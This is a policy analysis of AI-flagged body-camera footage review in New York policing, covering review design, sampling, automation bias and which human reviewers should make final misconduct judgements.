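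In their article for Vital City, the researchers claim that reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of recordings would probably uncover thousands of undocumented stops a month. But 1% of 183,000 recordings is 1,830, so the total would fall short of thousands even if every one showed an undocumented stop. A department could settle the question fairly cheaply by scoring a month of footage and having experts watch the 300 highest-scoring recordings.

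### From a ranking to a review procedure

The department still has to decide how to use a ranking, including how far down the list to go and what to show the reviewers. The New York work tested only some of the options.

| Design choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Review in order of score, as far as reviewer hours allow | The researchers simulated the ranking on past audits |
| Keep a random sample alongside the targeted one | The Monitor already uses random audits; the combination is a proposal |
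| Send borderline recordings to experts | Proposal |
| Show whole recordings instead of clips | The New York study did not compare them |
| Add a second reviewer who does not know of the flag | Two judges reviewed each encounter in one training sample, but there were no flags to hide |
| Train the model on reviewers' findings | The model learned from past expert reviews; regular retraining is a proposal |

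The NYPD's Truleo pilot could have provided evidence from daily use. Chohlas-Wood, a former NYPD analytics director, wrote in February 2026 that the department had published no results and had not said whether it would sign a permanent contract. He wants the department to evaluate any such tool rigorously before adopting it.

### Setting the threshold by hours

Training determines which recordings a classifier flags, regardless of how many people are available to watch them. With the illustrative tool and a base rate of 3%, New York would get about 52,000 flags a month. The Stanford-affiliated group's California footage averaged about 14 minutes a recording. If New York's is similar, watching every flagged recording would take 12,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 75 people.

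It makes more sense to base the flagging threshold on the hours reviewers have. A team with 70 hours a month can watch about 300 recordings of 14 minutes, so the threshold is the 300th-highest score that month. If the team gains a reviewer, the threshold falls.

The total number of flags doesn't measure conduct, because it stays at 300 whether conduct improves or gets worse. Whether a recording is flagged also depends on what other officers recorded that month. An officer could receive more flags in a quiet month than in a busy one without behaving any differently, so a department that adds up flags by officer should count findings instead.

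A single list also makes little sense because missing an unlawful use of force matters more than missing a swear word. A department could reserve some review hours for possible force, even if few of those flags prove correct, and send reviewers only the clearest cases of rudeness. Voigt and colleagues were also able to rank known stops by the probability that they were unconstitutional, although those probabilities were less reliable. An auditor who cares mainly about unlawful stops might prefer that ranking to a list of every missing form.

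### Keeping a random sample

Targeted review is good at finding individual cases but poor at measuring how common they are. If 36% of the top-scoring recordings show a stop, that does not mean 36% of all recordings do. The hit rate can also change because the department updated the software or hired more reviewers. Voigt and colleagues therefore suggest combining targeted and random sampling.

Random audits already yield too few stops for a precise estimate. Seven unreported stops out of 38 is a rate of 18%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 33%. The Monitor's audit a year earlier found 27%, so the improvement may be chance. If the Monitor moved half of the random audit's hours to targeted review, the estimate would become even less precise. It would be better to add hours for targeted review and keep the random audit's hours unchanged.

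A department can also combine the samples statistically. Suppose it had watched all of the top 300 recordings in the simulation and a random tenth of the other 856. The smaller group would contain about 11 stops, each standing for ten, so the estimated total would be

109 + (10 × 11) = 219

which is close to the true 216. In practice, the random tenth could easily contain 5 stops or 17, and the department would need to pool several months to get a stable figure. But this costs only 86 extra viewings and gives an estimate of how many stops the software misses. Without some unflagged recordings in the review, nobody can tell whether few findings mean good conduct or bad software.

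The random sample also provides a safeguard if officers learn which phrases the software flags. They might avoid those phrases but keep making the same kinds of stops. Targeted review would then show an improvement that doesn't appear in the random sample.

### Where to send borderline recordings

Voigt and colleagues suggest showing supervisors "edge cases" that fall between Level 2 and Level 3, where expertise is most useful. They also mention uncertainty sampling, a machine-learning method in which people label the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain, since these are usually the most informative for training.

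Both ideas would take reviewers' time away from working down the ranking. A recording scored at 95% is more likely to show a stop than one at 50%, but the model would probably learn less from it. In New York the conflict may be smaller than it seems, because few real low-level encounters score above 50%, so many of the recordings the model is unsure about would already be near the top of the list.

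A mid-range score may mean that the encounter is legally ambiguous, as when an officer sounds firm but never quite orders the person to stay, or that the transcript is too garbled to give the model much information. An ambiguous encounter needs a reviewer who knows the law well, while a garbled transcript may only need someone to listen to the audio. A quick first viewing could separate these cases before a department assigns its few legal experts.

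Quality-assurance staff would be a better choice of reviewer than sergeants. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Denerstein, first-line supervisors judged 2% of stops unlawful, while the NYPD's own Quality Assurance Section judged 6% unlawful and the Monitor's team 9%. Supervisors who approve almost everything are unlikely to do better with the hardest cases. Lawyers or retired judges could take the cases on which the quality-assurance staff disagree.

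### Clips or whole recordings

Commercial tools often direct supervisors to part of a recording. The Policing Project describes software that flags sections of video as positive or negative examples. Chohlas-Wood proposes a tool that would scan all NYPD footage and select short clips for supervisors, who would make the decisions. In Washington State, the Spokane County Sheriff's Office has received almost $1 million from the Department of Justice for a system that indexes events such as arrests and pursuits. According to the R Street Institute, a supervisor can search for "step out of the vehicle" and go straight to that moment.

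Clips save a lot of time, but they suit some questions better than others. Thirty seconds may be enough to tell whether an officer used a slur. But the legality of a stop depends on what the officer knew beforehand, so a clip that begins with "put your hands up" leaves out the most important part. The officer might have seen a weapon a minute earlier. A clip of a friendly exchange might also leave out a threat that came before it.

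Even a complete recording shows only one officer's view. In the consent-search part of the New York study, 1,770 stops had 3,695 videos, or about two each. At 14 minutes a video, watching every video of a stop would take almost half an hour. In 70 hours, reviewers could cover about 145 stops this way, compared with 300 if they watched only one recording per stop.

One compromise is to let reviewers dismiss a false alarm from the clip alone if it settles the matter, such as when the "threat" came from a television. Before making a finding against an officer, reviewers would have to watch the whole recording and any others of the same encounter. They should also note what they watched. Police1's *The always-on video era and the new demands* warns that automated flags shape what supervisors see first and "therefore what they believe happened", and calls for rules on how staff check and document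 the results.

To protect the public's privacy, the Policing Project recommends redacting personal information before footage reaches human reviewers. Manual redaction would be far too slow. A Spokane city study cited by the R Street Institute put it at roughly 11 minutes of staff time per minute of footage. Software could do this instead, but it should leave the officer's questions intact. A demand for someone's name or identification can help show that the person was not free to leave, even if the reviewer does not need to hear the answer.

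### A second reviewer who does not know of the flag

A reviewer who knows that software has flagged a recording may go looking for something wrong. After a dozen false alarms, the same reviewer may start dismissing flags too quickly. A second reviewer who does not know about the flag would guard against both tendencies.

A second reviewer who receives only flagged recordings will soon work out that they were flagged. To hide the flag, the department could remove the scores and labels and mix flagged recordings with the random sample, which reviewers have to watch anyway. Reviewers might still guess that the software had flagged the more confrontational recordings, but they could not be sure.

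Comparing the two sets of findings would also show how much the flag influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers who knew about the flag found violations in 40% of flagged recordings, and reviewers who didn't found them in 30% of the same recordings. If the department had assigned reviewers at random, the difference of ten percentage points would probably be due to the flag. The department could then change the training or the display before anyone relied on the findings.

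Reviewing everything twice would halve the number of recordings the team could cover. To save time, the team could instead re-review every recording that might lead to discipline, plus a random share of those the first reviewer cleared. Without the random share, the second review would protect officers from mistaken accusations but would never catch a reviewer who cleared real misconduct.

### Training the model on reviewers' findings

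Each review produces a new labelled example, and Voigt and colleagues propose using these to improve the model. They also suggest that investigators at the Civilian Complaint Review Board could label the footage they already watch. More examples should help, since the original model had few undocumented stops to learn from.

The choice of examples matters as much as the number. If the department trains only on flagged recordings, the model learns more about the kinds of stops it can already recognise. Treating every unflagged recording as clean would be worse. In the simulation, this would have mislabelled 107 stops, including many of the quiet or mostly visual ones that the model most needed to learn. Labels from complaint investigations would have a similar gap.

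The random sample also helps here because it includes stops the model would have missed. The best labels would come from reviewers who did not know the model's score, because otherwise the model could learn from judgements that its earlier output had influenced.

Retraining can also help a department keep up with changes in policing. The New York researchers acknowledge that their examples may not fully reflect recent reforms, including the ComplianceStat meetings. Before using a new version, the department should test it on recent, randomly chosen recordings kept out of training. If the new version finds fewer stops than the old one in the same number of viewings, the department can keep the old one.

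## Why keep the final judgement with a human, and with which human?

AI flags are currently wrong too often for a department to punish anyone based on a flag alone. That is a good reason to keep the final judgement with a human for now, but it would weaken as the software improved. The more lasting reasons are the need to consider the context of an encounter, guard against error, treat the accused fairly, choose a proportionate outcome, and have someone answer for the decision. These reasons support different kinds of human involvement, and none of them alone makes the officer's own supervisor the right person to decide.

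### Context that the software lacks

Many rules for police encounters require weighing all the circumstances together. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), for example, the US Supreme Court held that courts should decide this way whether someone voluntarily consented to a search. Voigt and colleagues list some relevant facts, including how many officers were present, whether they blocked the person's path or displayed weapons, and whether the person was effectively in custody. A transcript includes these facts only if somebody mentions them. If a finding must account for all the relevant facts and software considers only some of them, a person has to make the finding.

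Better models weaken the second premise. Keita and colleagues' Rochester system already records how many people appear in each 30-second window, whether anyone has drawn a weapon, and whether the officer and civilian touched. A later system might recognise a blocked doorway more reliably than a tired reviewer does. A department could also give it dispatch records, which show what the officer had heard over the radio.

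Some context would still be missing because nobody recorded it. Mustafa and Husain note that an event the footage supports is faithful to the recording, but "not necessarily to what happened". A human who only watches the recording lacks the same context. But a person can also ask the officer why he approached, ask the civilian what she understood, and look for a second camera. The need for context therefore supports using an investigator who can gather evidence more than a reviewer who only watches footage.

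The type of rule matters too. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green distinguishes rules, which have clear definitions and consequences, from standards, which leave room for discretion in individual cases. The test of whether someone was free to leave is a standard. A model trained on judges' decisions can predict how they would probably rule on a familiar kind of encounter, but it may do badly on one unlike its training examples. But the retired judges in New York often disagreed with each other. If a model matched the majority view as often as an individual judge did, including on unusual cases, the need to consider context would be a weak reason on its own to prefer the judge.

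### Catching errors before they harm an officer

Having reviewers watch the recording before they make a finding protects the officer only if they can tell false flags from real ones. Green cites discouraging evidence from London, where police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

Even fairly good reviewers would make many wrong findings where misconduct is rare. At a base rate of 3%, the illustrative tool described earlier is right about roughly 77 of every 1,000 recordings it flags and wrong about the other 923. Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly uphold 5% of the false ones. The number of adverse findings would be

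(0.90 × 77) + (0.05 × 923) ≈ 69 + 46 = 115

and 40% of them would be wrong. If a second reviewer with the same error rates also had to agree, and the two made their mistakes independently, there would be about 65 adverse findings, of which only two or three would be wrong. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both reviewers would watch the same misleading footage. The second review would also clear about seven more officers who had broken a rule.

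Mustafa and Husain advise against using AI outputs in disciplinary findings "without independent human and legal review". Their system links each claim to the relevant seconds of video, which makes checking easier. But they warn that such a link can make an incorrect claim look as though someone has already checked it.

Checking flags also does nothing for a civilian whose mistreatment the software missed, which is another reason to keep a random sample.

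### Hearing an explanation and giving reasons

An officer who faces punishment may have an explanation that the recording doesn't show. Fairness requires somebody to hear it, be willing to change their mind, and give reasons that the officer can challenge. Employment law and union contracts turn parts of this into enforceable rights, but fairness would require it even without them.

A human reviewer can take responsibility for her reasons, even if, as people sometimes do, she decided first and found them later. If she rejects an officer's explanation because the radio log contradicts it, the officer can question her about the log, and she can withdraw the finding or defend it on appeal. A language model can also read the officer's statement and write a reasoned decision, perhaps more patiently than a busy captain, but its text might cite the same log without describing what actually produced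 the decision. Green reports that people trusted algorithmic recommendations more when they came with explanations, even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

Green agrees that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, but he allows that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. He also cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

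A hearing is of little use if the officer doesn't know what to contest. According to Mustafa and Husain, a person who disputes an AI-generated claim needs to know that software generated it, which footage it cites, which version of the model produced it, and how often the system errs in similar conditions. The person also needs the log of the system's outputs. An officer who receives only a sergeant's conclusion might never learn that software was involved.

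The person the officer stopped also has a claim to fairness. The police hold the footage and the logs, and a reviewer may clear a flag without hearing the civilian's account. If an officer's explanation can change a finding of misconduct, the civilian's account could also change a finding that nothing was wrong.

### Choosing a proportionate outcome

Suppose two officers each fail to report a stop. One is a recruit who misunderstood the difference between Level 2 and Level 3, and the other is a veteran whose sergeant has corrected him twice. A fixed penalty would treat them alike. Choosing between instruction, retraining and dismissal means weighing intent, experience, earlier warnings and the harm done, and it is hard to say in advance how much each should count. Green makes the same point more broadly about public officials, whose policies often have ambiguous and conflicting goals.

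Discretion also lets a commander protect a friend or respond too weakly, as the Monitor found in Brooklyn South. It can lead to unfairly harsh decisions too. Green cites studies in which judges often made more punitive decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

Automatic penalties would not necessarily prevent favouritism, because software trained on past discipline could repeat it. A department can instead limit discretion by publishing a range of penalties for each violation and requiring written reasons and a second signature for any penalty outside that range. Some agencies already require written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override an algorithm, and Green wants researchers to test whether such requirements help.

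### Someone to answer for the decision

One reason to put a person in charge of the decision is that whoever punishes an officer should be able to explain the decision, correct it if it was wrong, and accept blame if it was careless. A department can repair software or switch it off, but blaming it would achieve nothing.

The person who makes the final judgement may take the blame without having had much control. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial-recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green assigns more responsibility to the companies and to the chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

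Philosophical work on "meaningful human control" helps explain what was missing. The phrase became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, and Green notes that there is no consensus on what it requires. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

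A sergeant who approves every flag fails the tracking condition, because the outcome would be the same whether or not the officer had a good explanation. A sergeant who reviews carefully but doesn't know that most flags are false fails the tracing condition, as does a chief who bought the tool without asking about its accuracy. The person who makes the decision must therefore know how often the tool errs, have time to examine the evidence, and be free to reject the flag.

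*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that merely having a human present is not enough. It adds that researchers have studied the technical and organisational sides of oversight much more than moral deliberation and responsibility. To address this, it proposes that overseers practise examining critical questions, listening, and balancing conflicting perspectives.

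### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Green mainly argues that requiring a human decision can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these approaches requires. Requiring a human decision still reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed tools with less scrutiny. The vendor and the agency can then take credit for a tool's successes and blame its failures on the person who used it.

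One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, and that if it does change them, the court should ask whether it is accurate and fair enough to influence them.

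A police department could make the same mistake if it answered complaints about racial bias in its software by saying that a sergeant reviews every flag. It could also mislead the public about how much footage people watch. Truleo's press release about Findlay advertised "100% Body Camera Review", which presumably meant that software had analysed all the recordings, since the product exists to spare people from watching them.

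There are several replies to Green. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research results as mixed and tries to identify the conditions that make oversight effective. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

Reviewing footage also differs from many of the tasks Green discusses. He describes an irony of automation, in which agencies adopt systems because they outperform people in some respect and then ask those people to check them. The case for flagging software is that it is faster than a retired judge, and it doesn't have to be better at judging stops. The reviewer can also watch the encounter and reach an independent conclusion, whereas a judge with a risk score has no similar way to check whether a defendant will reoffend.

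Green's proposal allows this division of work. He would base an algorithm's role on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, and most misconduct findings fit that description. Choosing which recording to watch next needs much less discretion. For that kind of task, he would allow an imperfect algorithm to help if rigorous research showed a benefit. But the department must keep the flag from influencing the finding, or the algorithm will affect a decision that Green would reserve for people.

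Green's concern about legitimacy is harder to answer. Good reviewers can correct a tool's mistakes, but their presence doesn't show that the department should have bought it. Green would require agencies to justify a tool publicly, with experiments on how people use it, and to get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar process for surveillance technology in 2018. Under such a rule, a police department would have to show the city council how well reviewers performed with the AI's flags before using the tool. This would strengthen human review, which Green does not want to abolish.

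### Supervisors, auditors, boards and monitors

The choice of reviewer can change the result even when the footage is the same. Keita and colleagues asked two trained annotators to mark which of 500 half-minute clips from Rochester police recordings deserved review. One marked 278 and the other marked 59. The first annotator had also marked all but three of those 59, so the two differed mainly in how serious something had to be before they marked it. They disagreed most about clips involving searches and interactions between officers and members of the public.

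In a separate, informal session, Rochester reviewers compared two recordings. Those thinking about tactics said the recordings had nothing in common, while those thinking about procedure and liability saw two traffic stops in which uncooperative drivers at first refused to get out. Two annotators and one informal session cannot show how much reviewers vary in general, and the annotators were judging priority for review, not misconduct. But the results suggest that a department should choose its reviewers as carefully as its software.

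| Reviewer | Knowledge | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Knows the officer, the unit and the area | Low, because the supervisor works with the officer and may share the blame | Can instruct the officer at once and refer serious cases |
| Internal auditor | Knows the rules and can compare units | Outside the officer's chain of command but inside the department | Can report violations, but commanders usually decide what follows |
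| Civilian board | Can investigate and hear the civilian's account | Outside the department | Often limited to recommending discipline |
| Court monitor | Has legal expertise and can follow trends | Reports to a judge | Can seek court-ordered reforms, but does not discipline officers |

Supervisors can judge footage with local knowledge and act on it quickly. A sergeant may know that the officer who made a stop was looking for a robbery suspect, and can correct a minor mistake the same day. But the sergeant may have approved the stop, and may depend on the officer during the next shift. In New York, first-line supervisors judged far fewer stops unlawful than the department's auditors or the Monitor's team did.

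Internal auditors can more easily apply one standard across many units, but they depend on commanders to act, as the Brooklyn South case shows. Civilian boards can consider how an encounter seemed to the civilian involved. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board handles complaints about discourtesy and offensive language as well as force, although the police commissioner makes the final decision on discipline. A board that works mainly from complaints would see few of the encounters that only software finds, unless the department sent it the flags.

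A court monitor is the most independent of the four and can show whether the others are applying the law correctly. But monitors exist only where a court has ordered one, and their teams are too small to handle routine cases.

It makes sense to divide the work according to these strengths. Supervisors could supply context and handle minor corrections, while auditors check a random sample of their decisions. Auditors would make the finding whenever it could lead to discipline or reflect badly on the supervisor's own unit. A civilian board could review serious cases and those that depend on how the officer treated someone. This would take more staff than sending every flag to a sergeant, so a department might have to review fewer recordings.

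### What police and community representatives said

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about whether people would accept such a system. It reports on a one-day workshop in the UK with 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. Mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI, with an explicit focus on racial bias. They could rate each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. Medium risk meant that police should deploy the AI only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

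One of the uses rated was AI review of body-camera footage to identify misconduct. The information sheet gave Truleo as an example and listed accountability and efficiency among the expected benefits. The risks it listed included biased errors, officers becoming more formal, commanders using the tool unevenly, and some officers learning to avoid flags. Four of the five ratings were medium risk, and one was between low and medium. By contrast, all four groups that rated software for predicting reoffending called it unacceptable.

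Participants liked that footage review would add accountability without replacing an existing human process. They doubted how much it would find, because cameras are sometimes off and officers can use them selectively. They also wanted the software to highlight good conduct. They suggested monitoring through community input and "dip sampling" (spot checks). Some feared that supervisors would lack the resources to review footage properly and would rely too heavily on the AI.

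Across the 13 uses, participants were more accepting of tools that added information than of tools that might replace human judgement. But a human's involvement was not enough to reassure them. When discussing recruitment software, they objected that people propose human-in-the-loop safeguards without explaining how these would work in practice.

The ratings are a poor guide to public opinion. The researchers recruited mainly through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a UK programme to address racial disparities in policing, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. All the groups also considered the uses in the same order, which may have influenced their answers. Jorgensen and colleagues caution against applying the ratings in countries where police routinely carry guns, and say it would be a misuse of the study to cite it as support for adopting a technology. For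 an American department, the most useful part of the study is the participants' reasons, especially their worry about overstretched supervisors.

### A muted camera and a disrespectful tone

The arguments for human judgement are weaker for some kinds of flag than for others. If an officer mutes the camera for four minutes during a stop, software can detect the gap almost without help. A person has little need to confirm that the sound is missing, either to supply context or to catch errors.

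Missing audio doesn't prove that the officer broke a rule. The microphone may have failed, or the policy may allow officers to mute it while talking to a confidential informant. If the policy also requires officers to state their reason aloud before muting, software could check for that statement, but the officer should still be able to explain its absence to a person. The system could reasonably request an explanation automatically, but a person should consider the reply before the department imposes any discipline.

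If the software flags an officer for sounding disrespectful, a reviewer needs to watch the whole encounter and hear from both people. "Sit down, sir" can be polite, sarcastic or urgent, depending on the officer's voice and what has just happened. The Rochester system can mark parts of the footage where an officer's tone seems inconsistent with what the camera shows, but that doesn't establish disrespect.

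Reasonable people may disagree about what counts as disrespect, so leaving the decision to a human doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the officer's sergeant decides alone, the result may depend mostly on what that sergeant considers normal. A small panel that includes someone from outside the police would be fairer. If its members disagreed, instructing the officer would be easier to justify than disciplining them. Slurs are different because a policy can ban specific words, but someone must still check whether the officer was quoting another person. For tone in general, a department should first test whether the software finds enough real problems to justify the reviewers' time.

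## How well do human reviewers judge what is flagged?

A reviewer can clear an officer who broke the rules or uphold a flag against one who did nothing wrong. New York has detailed records of reviewers wrongly clearing officers, although auditors rather than software selected the encounters. Most of the evidence on wrongly upheld flags comes from experiments outside policing.

### Supervisors who approve almost everything

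An officer's supervisor reviews a reported stop first. Executives in the officer's command also inspect some stops, the NYPD's Quality Assurance Section (QAS) audits reports from every command, and the Monitor's team audits a random sample. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) compares the four groups' judgments for the first half of 2025. Figures for the last quarter come from *Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026), filed in August. The table gives the share of encounters that each group judged lawful. A frisk is a pat-down for weapons, while a search goes further, for example into pockets.

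| Reviewer | Stops, first half | Frisks, first half | Searches, first half | Stops, last quarter | Frisks, last quarter | Searches, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 99% | 95% | 94% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Command executives (self-inspections in the later report) | 92% | 88% | 86% | 93% | 84% | 89% |
| QAS | 92% | 81% | 82% | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| The Monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% | 91% | 76% | 75% |

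If the Monitor is right, supervisors caught at most 1 in 11 unlawful stops in the first half of the year. This figure assumes that the Monitor also rejected every stop the supervisors rejected, so the true share may be lower. The next table shows the same calculation for each type of encounter, using third-quarter figures from Denerstein (2026), in *Thirtieth Report*.

| Period in 2025 | Unlawful stops caught, at most | Unlawful frisks caught, at most | Unlawful searches caught, at most |
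|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 9% | 19% | 22% |
| Third quarter | 17% | 22% | 26% |
| Last quarter | 22% | 33% | 32% |

The shares rose, but the figures for stops are based on very few decisions. In the last quarter, 2% of the Monitor's sample of 405 stops was about eight stops. Denerstein called the improvement minimal.

A supervisor's approval is weak evidence that a stop was lawful. Of every 100 stops in the first half of 2025, the Monitor would reject 11 and supervisors rejected 1. At least 10 of the 99 stops that supervisors approved were therefore unlawful, almost the same rate as among all 100.

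Supervisors also did not reject more stops in units where officers broke the law more often. In a February 2025 report, the Monitor's team judged 25% of stops by Neighborhood Safety Teams and 36% of those by Public Safety Teams unlawful. Supervisors put the figure at 1%. They also approved 49 of 50 stops by Community Response Teams, another specialised unit, while the Monitor's team judged 16% of that unit's stops unlawful.

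### How reliable the Monitor's figures are

These comparisons depend on the Monitor being right. According to Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor*, two members of her team independently review each stop report and its video, and if they disagree, the Deputy Monitor decides. The NYPD then sees the results and can contest them before the Monitor makes a final determination.

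The Monitor accepts an officer's written account unless the video clearly contradicts it. But officers in the specialised units often describe different encounters with the same phrases, such as "an L-shaped object resembling a weapon". If some of those descriptions are untrue, the Monitor's figures understate the number of unlawful stops.

*An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study by CUNY ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, reports a similar gap. The retired judges whose decisions helped train the software found 19% of reported stops unconstitutional, while NYPD supervisors had identified a problem in 1%.

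Comparisons between the Monitor and QAS are less exact because they draw different samples. In the last quarter of 2025, the Monitor's sample of 405 stops included 55 extra stops by Community Response Teams, which QAS was not auditing at the time, and 50 extra stops on public housing property.

Denerstein describes the two sets of audits as generally aligned, but they still differed widely on frisks. The Monitor's team judged 24% of 199 frisks unlawful, while QAS judged 11% unlawful in its own sample. Excluding the Community Response Teams' 50 frisks, of which 17 were unlawful, would lower the Monitor's rate only to about 21%. The extra housing stops probably don't explain the rest of the difference, because 85% of frisks by Housing Bureau officers were lawful.

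### Poor judgement or reluctance

The approval figures don't show whether supervisors failed to recognise violations or recognised them and let them pass. Training would help supervisors who misunderstand the law, but not those who are protecting colleagues.

Some commanders seem reluctant to find fault with their officers. Denerstein (2025) reports in the *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* that commanding officers at meetings of the NYPD's Early Intervention Committee too often failed to recognise problematic behaviour, or justified it by calling the officer an "active cop", even with the officer's record in front of them. The Monitor's team also found that several borough and command executives had watched too little footage of their specialised teams to identify their officers' deficiencies.

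Repeated instruction did little to stop sergeants in the Bronx's 46th Precinct from missing violations. From late 2023 to September 2024, the precinct recorded 61 failures by four sergeants to identify an officer's unlawful action, 21 of them by one sergeant. The quarterly total rose from 11 to 25 over that period, and the precinct responded only with instruction or training. Denerstein chose this one precinct as an example of lax accountability, and the total may have risen partly because auditors found more violations. But a lack of information cannot fully explain why a sergeant keeps missing violations after so many corrections.

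A department spokesperson did not address Denerstein's specific findings on the specialised units when Amsterdam News (2026) asked about them. The spokesperson said reported stops had fallen from more than 680,000 in 2011 to under 30,000 in 2025, and acknowledged that there was more work to do. Supervisors now have far fewer stops to review, so volume is a weaker excuse for approving nearly all of them.

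If supervisors reviewed software flags the way they review stop reports, most of the tool's benefit would disappear. At a base rate of 3%, about 77 of every 1,000 recordings flagged by the illustrative tool from the earlier sections contain a violation. Supervisors caught at most 22% of the violations among stops in the last quarter. Reviewers who caught the same share of the 77 violations would uphold about 17 of those flags and wrongly clear the officers in the other 60.

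### What happened to 305 unlawful stops

An officer's command may do little about a violation even when someone else has identified it. In the first half of 2025, QAS judged 305 stops unlawful and sent them back to the commands. Denerstein tracked how the commands responded.

| Command's response | Stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed the officer | 150 | 49% |
| Took no action | 97 | 32% |
| Rejected the finding | 29 | 10% |
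| Made an entry in the department's feedback system | 21 | 7% |
| Imposed command discipline | 8 | 3% |

A feedback entry, the NYPD's mildest sanction, is a supervisor's comment in the personnel system. Command discipline is a more serious penalty that an officer's own command can issue. In 126 cases, or 41%, the command did nothing or rejected the auditors' conclusion.

People, not software, raised all 305 cases, so the cases test only how humans decide outcomes. Even that test is imperfect, because each case began with a completed finding rather than a flag. A commander might dismiss a software flag more readily than an auditor's conclusion, or might take it more seriously if the system kept a record that an outsider could inspect.

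The commands may have been right about some of the 29 findings they rejected. But Denerstein considers it inconsistent with basic auditing principles for the unit under audit to overrule the auditor. Her own team's procedure is a better model, because the team hears the NYPD's objections but the Monitor makes the final determination.

Denerstein reports that QAS identified 1,083 unlawful stops between October 2023 and September 2024. Commands made 26 feedback entries and imposed no command discipline, so 2.4% of the stops led to any sanction. In the first half of 2025, the share was higher but still only 9.5%.

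### Accepting a flag that is wrong

Reviewers might accept false flags. New York's supervisors rarely find against officers, but software could change how they judge, and departments elsewhere may have stricter supervisors. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking automation bias. It can lead a reviewer to uphold a false flag, which is called an error of commission. It can also cause errors of omission, where the reviewer overlooks something the machine did not point out, such as an unlawful frisk three minutes into a recording that the software flagged for swearing at the end.

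No published experiment appears to have tested how supervisors judge body-camera footage after software flags it. The National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, says that AI evaluations of footage are similar to human reviews, but gives no data. Even if true, this claim is about people and software working separately. To test for automation bias, researchers would have to show reviewers the same recordings with and without flags, and deliberately include some wrong flags.

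The nearest comparison may be radiology, where specialists also interpret ambiguous images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

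Evidence from public officials is more mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received recommendations from a pretrial risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. The algorithm on its own performed worse than the judge, so copying it would have led to more mistakes. This offers some reassurance that the judge did not accept the recommendations blindly, but it also suggests that an algorithm can add little when human judgement is already good.

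Earlier experiments in the Netherlands tested automation bias more directly. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants identical advice about a school staffing decision, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the advice. They found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert, either in the first two samples of 605 and 904 people or in a later one of 1,345 civil servants.

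The second of those experiments did find selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a negative assessment of someone from a stereotyped minority, whether it came from software or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

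Police officers can also be selective about which recommendations they follow. In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. This selectivity protects against some false flags, but it also means software may fail to correct a supervisor's existing view of an officer.

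*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. Racial bias in a footage tool would be even harder to notice for a reviewer who sees one flag at a time, because it may appear only as a difference between rates across hundreds of recordings.

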